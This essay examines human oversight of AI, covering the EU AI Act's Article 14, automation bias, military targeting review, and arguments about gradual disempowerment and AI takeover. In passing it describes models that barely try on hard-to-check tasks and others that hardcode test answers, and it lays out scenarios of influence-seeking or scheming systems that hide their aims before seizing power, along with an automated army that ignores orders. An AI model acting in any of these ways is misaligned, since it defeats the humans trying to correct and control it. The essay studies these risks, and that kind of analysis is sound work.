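The most detailed rule for civilian uses is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

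Making people aware of automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it. The review of experiments described earlier found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and people who know about it can still miss errors when there are many to catch. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that regulators can enforce a duty to enable awareness. They also point out that system design and working conditions contribute to the bias, and that the Act's focus on providers does not deal with these causes adequately. For example, an employer can undo a software company's safeguards by giving a recruiter 400 applications to check in a morning.

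The Act requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify a number of staff or cases. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from street cameras, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for police, border or asylum work. This resembles the second reading of a mammogram, and the second check adds most if the person doing it has not seen the first person's answer.

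These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 would therefore not have applied to Maven or Lavender even if a European army had used them. If a police force later adopted the same software to find suspects, the Act would apply to that use.

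### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that most of them require oversight that people cannot provide. The policies depend on officials to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it only then. The experiments he reviews suggest that people often defer to bad advice and reject good advice.

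He thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail. An agency that wants to use an unreliable or unfair program can answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews the results. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company that produced the score kept its method secret. The court relied partly on the judges' freedom to disagree with the score. If judges seldom use that freedom well, it protects defendants less than it protects the program from criticism.

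European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves every decision. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies heavily on it.

Green's argument applies to weapons. Officials stress that a commander approves every strike, but after Minab it is more useful to ask whether that commander had the time and information to notice a school.

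But Green may be too pessimistic about some tasks. In classifying birds, where people were already better than AI, people working with AI did better than either alone. Human reviewers also do more than catch errors. A rejected asylum seeker can explain a missing document to an official, who can look for facts that were never in the file. Green does not want to remove people. He wants an agency to show evidence, before it adopts a program, that the program is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit both to public review. An army cannot publish how its targeting software works, but it could show its evidence to a parliamentary committee or an independent testing office.

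### Requirements that an inspector could check

Rules would be easier to enforce if they specified things that somebody can count or test. Limits on place, time and target type are the most dependable of these for a weapon that people cannot supervise in flight because, like the fence around a factory robot, they do not rely on anyone's attention. An officer could restrict a drone to attacking tanks, for the next five minutes, in an area that a scout has just searched. The time limit matters because a car at 50 km/h can cover more than 8 kilometres in ten minutes, the time that the drones near Bakhmut reportedly flew before they began their search.

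Such limits still depend on software to recognise a tank and on navigation that works despite jamming. They also don't help much when a fixed building is mislabelled, because it will be exactly where the list puts it. Reviewers need time to check these targets, so a rule could require at least half an hour for each fixed site. By the earlier estimate for Minab, ten people could review 1,000 targets at that rate in a little over a week. Half an hour would be far too long for an incoming missile, so the minimum has to depend on the type of target.

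A reviewer can meet a minimum review time by leaving a case open without examining it, so the rule should also list things to check, such as a recent photograph and public business listings. Staffing rules can preserve the review time for each target. If a commander wants to double the number of targets, the rule could require twice as many reviewers or twice as many days. The Pentagon instead cut its civilian-harm staff before the Minab strike.

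None of this proves that the reviewers catch errors. To find out, an agency has to test the people and the machine together, under realistic time pressure. Suppose a military command mixes 50 targets it knows are wrong into an exercise list of 1,000, and the reviewers reject 40 of them. They have caught 80%, although with only 50 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If they reject only 7, they are doing about as poorly as the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The military command should also count how many correct targets the reviewers reject, and repeat the test after each major software update.

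Test results also need to have consequences. When the US Army tested Patriot crews with rewritten software, the crews still made friendly-fire errors, and the system stayed in service. A stronger rule would set in advance the minimum share of the system's errors that a crew must catch, and withdraw permission to use the system for that task whenever a crew falls below it.

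## From narrow machines to general-purpose AI: could control be lost by degrees?

An army can withdraw a faulty targeting program only if its officers can still choose targets without it. Hospitals, banks and tax offices likewise need staff who can take over if their software has to be withdrawn. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole society could lose this ability to manage without AI, one sensible step at a time. They argue that this would not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems, and that it could end in human extinction.

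### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
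4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and cannot recover.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to people for their work. A café can sell coffee because its customers have money, and most of them earn it by working. If AI did most of the work, businesses would gradually shift to serving whoever had the money instead. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does sums, but somebody has to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the sums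 and choose them too.

People might live comfortably for a long time on shares or state payments while making fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, called absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become hard to afford.

Governments also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers when they were still autocracies, and this helped turn them into democracies about two generations later. By contrast, a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. This is probably the best evidence for the thesis, but it is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at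 least while the state still needs its citizens for other things. Automated security forces would remove one of those needs. They would also remove the possibility that soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, since an autonomous drone attacks whatever its software classifies as a target.

The argument about culture is harder to test. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now write, recommend and summarise, and might in time spread ideas that are bad for people without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which behave the same way after a few lines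 of prompting. The harm was minor, and people did most of the spreading.

Democracies rely on one institution to correct another, but the fifth step gives reason to doubt that this will be enough. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now rely on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their profits lobbying against the tax, much as the tobacco industry once used its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

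### Slow decline, collapse and sudden takeover

Several earlier and later accounts describe a similar loss of control. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells a story in two parts. In the first, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", machines become very good at reaching measurable goals that are only rough substitutes for what people want. For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes, or might discourage people from reporting them. People fix such problems for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

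Current models show hints of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, and links related faults to how developers grade such work in training. This is one researcher's impression rather than a measurement.

In the second part of Christiano's account, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because being useful helps them gain it. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. People could also lose control quietly. For example, a general might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

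In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, each weaken society a little until some event causes a collapse. Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) focuses on decision-making. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises it as a prediction that people will hand over more and more decisions to AI, without challenging it, until they pass a tipping point and lose control of society.

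All of these differ from the better-known fear of a sudden takeover, in which a scheming AI hides its real aims while people can still correct it, then seizes power.

| Account | How people lose control | Does AI need aims of its own? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No | A slow loss of influence that people cannot reverse |
| Christiano, first part | Machines pursue what people can measure | No | A slow drift away from what people want |
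| Christiano, second part | Some systems seek influence | Yes | A chain of failures, or orders that nothing obeys |
| Kasirzadeh | Many harms weaken society | Not necessarily | A shock causes a collapse |
| Krook | People hand over their decisions | Not necessarily | A tipping point |
| Sudden takeover | A scheming AI outwits people | Yes | An abrupt seizure of power |

A perfect test for scheming would prevent the sudden takeover but would do little about the slow decline, in which every system may do what its owner asked. The slow decline could also lead to a sudden takeover. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that AI systems could dispossess people for good only if they controlled military force that people could not overcome. Armies that had already automated their weapons would have given them that force. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano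 said that in the most likely scenarios very few people still understand the most important areas of activity.

### Why each side drops human approval

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive most of this loss of control. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. A simple invented game shows how such competition can leave everyone worse off, even when each side chooses sensibly.

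Two hostile armies each score 10 points for security while their officers approve every drone attack. An army that drops approval reacts faster and takes 4 points from a rival that keeps it. If both drop approval, the advantages cancel out. Each army that drops approval also makes an accidental war more likely, which lowers each army's score by 3 points. The table gives army A's score first.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
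|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **A drops approval** | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

A does better by dropping approval whether B keeps it (11 instead of 10) or drops it (4 instead of 3). The same is true for B, so both armies drop approval and end up with 4, when they could have had 10 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two banks could face the same choice if staff approval slows their trading and a faulty program at one bank can start a panic that hurts both.

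A gains only 1 point by dropping approval but loses 7 when B drops it. Similarly, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that each country may do best by insisting that its enemies keep people in control of their weapons. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Procedure required him to alert his superiors, but he judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov's judgement protected Americans as much as Soviet citizens.

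An agreement to keep such people in place would be hard to check, because inspectors cannot see whether a program waits for an officer's approval as easily as they can count missiles. Fujimoto and Benz note that decades of talks have not produced a verification system for the treaty against biological weapons, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

The dilemma disappears if the side that delegates loses more from mistakes than it gains from delegating. Suppose an army loses 5 points instead of 3 from its own accidents, while its rival still loses 3. Army A now scores one point less by dropping approval than by keeping it (9 instead of 10 if B keeps approval, and 2 instead of 3 if B drops it). The same is true for B, so both armies keep approval. Many firms are in this position. Knight Capital paid for its own runaway program, and a chemical company loses the sale if its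 controller ruins the product. When the harm falls on people outside the firm, a law that makes the firm pay for it can have the same effect.

The table also doesn't apply where human review adds nothing. People who could hardly tell fake hotel reviews from real ones made the AI's results worse by intervening. If dropping approval also saved each army 7 points, both would score 11 by dropping it. Rivals who deal with each other for years and can observe each other's choices may also hold back, because each knows the other can retaliate.

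### What a general-purpose model adds

A company that regrets automating one narrow task can usually hire people to do it again. Four things make this harder when the same general-purpose model does many kinds of work.

People can delegate the supervisor's job as well. Anthropic already has another AI system approve its agents' actions, with good reason, since that system caught more dangerous commands than people did. But somebody then has to supervise that system, and people can delegate this job to a model too. Christiano argues that once AI systems can outthink people, only other AI systems can supervise them, and those may have the same faults.

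The same error can also occur in many places at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use 100 different programs, and each program fails independently on one day in 100. On an average day, one hospital is in trouble and can send its patients to the others. If all 100 use the same model and it fails on one day in 100, each hospital still averages one failure every 100 days, but they all fail on the same day, when none can help another. Buying from different companies may not fully solve this. Fujimoto and Benz describe war simulations in which researchers put five language models in charge of invented countries, and all five tended to escalate the conflict. Those models are now old, but companies still train their models on similar data in similar ways.

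Meanwhile, the human skills needed as a fallback decline in many fields at once. A plant that loses its skilled operators can borrow some from another plant, but not if every plant has made the same change and technicians, engineers and managers elsewhere have also stopped practising. People may even stop learning a skill before AI has mastered it, because students and employers do not want to invest in training for work they expect to disappear. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends preparing society to survive the deliberate shutdown of critical infrastructure. Otherwise, switching off a dangerous system could do so much damage that nobody would dare.

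Finally, a general-purpose model may pursue aims that nobody gave it. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models often cheat to score well, for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. This shows that training can produce results the developers did not intend, but it is not evidence that the models want power, and their behaviour is still not very consistent. The valve controller in Yokkaichi could have a similar fault, but it could only move two valves.

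Narrow systems are not harmless by comparison. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap, *G*, between what AI can do and what people can control:

*G*(*t*) = *C*AI(*t*) − *C*control(*t*)

The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than people's capacity to monitor and stop it. The paper acknowledges that neither has an agreed measure, so the formula cannot show how close anyone is to losing control. But the formula does not require AI to be better than people at everything. A limited system can be hard to control if an organisation uses it at large scale or connects it to important decisions, as the US military did with target lists in Iran.

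### Robots that build robots

Even very capable software still needs people to build chip factories, repair power lines and dig up copper. As long as it does, workers keep some influence over it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, describes three stages through which this dependence might end.

In the first stage, AI decides what human workers do. They might wear cameras and microphones and follow its instructions in real time. By the note's guess, this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by doubling the number of manual workers. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build factories that make more robots. In the third, very small machines build objects at the scale of atoms.

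The second stage matters most here, because growth no longer depends on human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of this growth in two ways. American manufacturers in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one. The other estimate assumes a robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive as the average labourer. It would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of new factories, they again arrive at about a year, though an appendix also mentions "a few years".

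Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. According to the note, the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, for example, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. The note suggests, by analogy with how fast fruit flies and rats breed, that the number of robots might eventually double within days or weeks.

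Today's robots are far from this. The latest doubling of the world's robots that Davidson and Hadshar cite took six years, and people built and installed the new ones. By the note's method, a UBTech humanoid working day and night at 30 to 50% of a person's productivity would do $36,000 to $60,000 worth of work a year. Even without repairs, it would take 20 to 33 months to cover a cost of $100,000. That is not hopelessly slow, but the robot can do only a few of the jobs involved. A single step that still needs people, such as mining one metal or fixing one kind of machine, could hold up the whole process. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-growing type of equipment could also hold it up.

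If robots learned to do every step, governments would face much more pressure than in the payoff table. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race. A democracy that kept human workers and slow planning rules might then fear for its survival.

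### Jedlička's critique: where is the resistance?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse, while real societies also have negative feedback, in which harm provokes opposition that slows the technology. He does not deny that competition could lead firms to replace workers.

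He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. People who feel a machine is limiting their freedom may resist it for that reason alone, while others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them. He therefore expects political conflict between supporters and opponents of AI, possibly violent, rather than a smooth decline.

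He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States has mostly left AI companies alone. Disempowerment that is "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, would have to overcome these differences. Public fear could also change the course of AI before the technology is ready, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

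This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth and uniform decline, but it is less damaging to the central argument, because the resistance he describes often depends on the influence that people are supposed to be losing. A strike hurts a film studio because the studio needs writers. If it could make the same films without them, it could ignore the strike. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of the Luddites and the threshing-machine riots was often short-lived. Protesters can also win through votes, boycotts or sabotage, but Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and policing to make some of these harder.

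Much therefore depends on when people resist. They have a good chance of success while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, or could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest interrupts it. He gives no probabilities, so his paper adds other possible futures without showing that the gradual one is unlikely.

### AI as a normal technology

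Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to a different part of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They view it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Before a new AI method affects society, a company must turn it into a useful product, individuals must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. The last stage can take a very long time. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys AI, so people have many opportunities to shape the result.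 On this view, there are many chances to stop the step-by-step loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

They also think people can control AI without first giving it good values. Many limits on a system can lie outside it, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank could require two employees to sign any transfer above a million dollars, however clever its software became.

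Evidence from the slower industries supports them. Humanoid robots are still mostly in trials, and the chemical plant in Yokkaichi kept its old interlocks. Programmers have moved much faster. Many could have kept checking their agents' commands but stopped because it was more convenient, even before Anthropic made automatic approval the default.

According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay also argues that researchers who worry about AI's values assume it will act by itself where the stakes are high, and that people don't deploy safety-critical systems this way. The claim about deployment is true of most factories, but less clearly true of drones that fly without a radio link or agents that change companies' live databases.

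Critics have challenged the prediction of slow change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI is enough even if it lacks good values. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make it a continuation of earlier technologies. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That looks less certain now that Anthropic estimates Claude led about a quarter of its AI research in August 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think their case depends on self-improving AI being far off, because adoption of even a rapidly improving model would have to wait for customers, regulators and courts.

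Both sides could be partly right. Slow adoption gives institutions more time to respond, which would make gradual disempowerment less likely to happen unnoticed. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a fast takeover, and a process that took 40 years could still end badly if nobody used that time.

### Taking delegation back

Organisations sometimes reverse decisions to automate. Toyota brought back some manual work, and the US Air Force took firing decisions away from Patriot crews after the deaths in Iraq. If such reversals were normal, small steps towards AI would be much less dangerous, because people could undo them.

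In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They point out that programs have been finding software flaws at a superhuman rate for years. Governments did not ban these tools, and defenders learned to use them too. The essay is about people who misuse AI, but the same approach could apply to people who depend on it. Organisations could keep several suppliers, train staff to work without the software, and repair what breaks.

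They admit that the American government is bad at building resilience, because it requires legislators, agencies, schools, hospitals and companies to act together, and years of accumulated procedure have made that difficult. This matters because a country that wanted to take back delegated decisions across its economy would need the same kind of cooperation.

The successful reversals were also fairly easy. Toyota still employed veterans who knew how to make crankshafts by hand, and the change saved money. The Air Force's order came when Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire, so the loss of speed did no harm. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when few people remember the work and a firm that returns to it loses customers. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. But they expect such rules to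 be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to avoid a rule the more money it costs them. They say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The two sides predict different things about how organisations and economies will respond to better AI, and researchers could track several of them.

| What to measure | Would favour gradual disempowerment | Would favour its critics |
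|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | It falls for years while the economy grows | It stays near 60% as AI spreads |
| Large corporate decisions and spending | AI makes more of them without supervision | People still make the important ones |
| Firms that keep human review | They lose customers to firms that drop it | They keep their customers, or gain some |
| Response to a serious failure | The organisation keeps the system because nobody can do the work | It withdraws the system and copes |
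| Persuasion | AI gets people to act against their own interests much better than trained persuaders do | Trained people do about as well |

The last row comes from a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect AI to do little better than trained teams at forecasting political events. If they are wrong about persuasion, the argument about culture becomes much stronger.

The labour market has so far looked normal. The critics' 2026 essay cites American unemployment below 5%, average economic growth, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. This is evidence against rapid replacement, but weaker evidence about what comes later. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so good wages today would be consistent with both that model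 and the critics' view.

A planned shutdown would be more informative than another year of wage figures. A tax office could process its returns without AI for one week a year and record the delays and mistakes. If the delay stayed at 20% from year to year, the office would know it could still manage without AI. If the delay grew from 20% to 200%, the office would know it was losing the ability to switch the software off, and it could start retraining people while some of them still remembered how to do the job.
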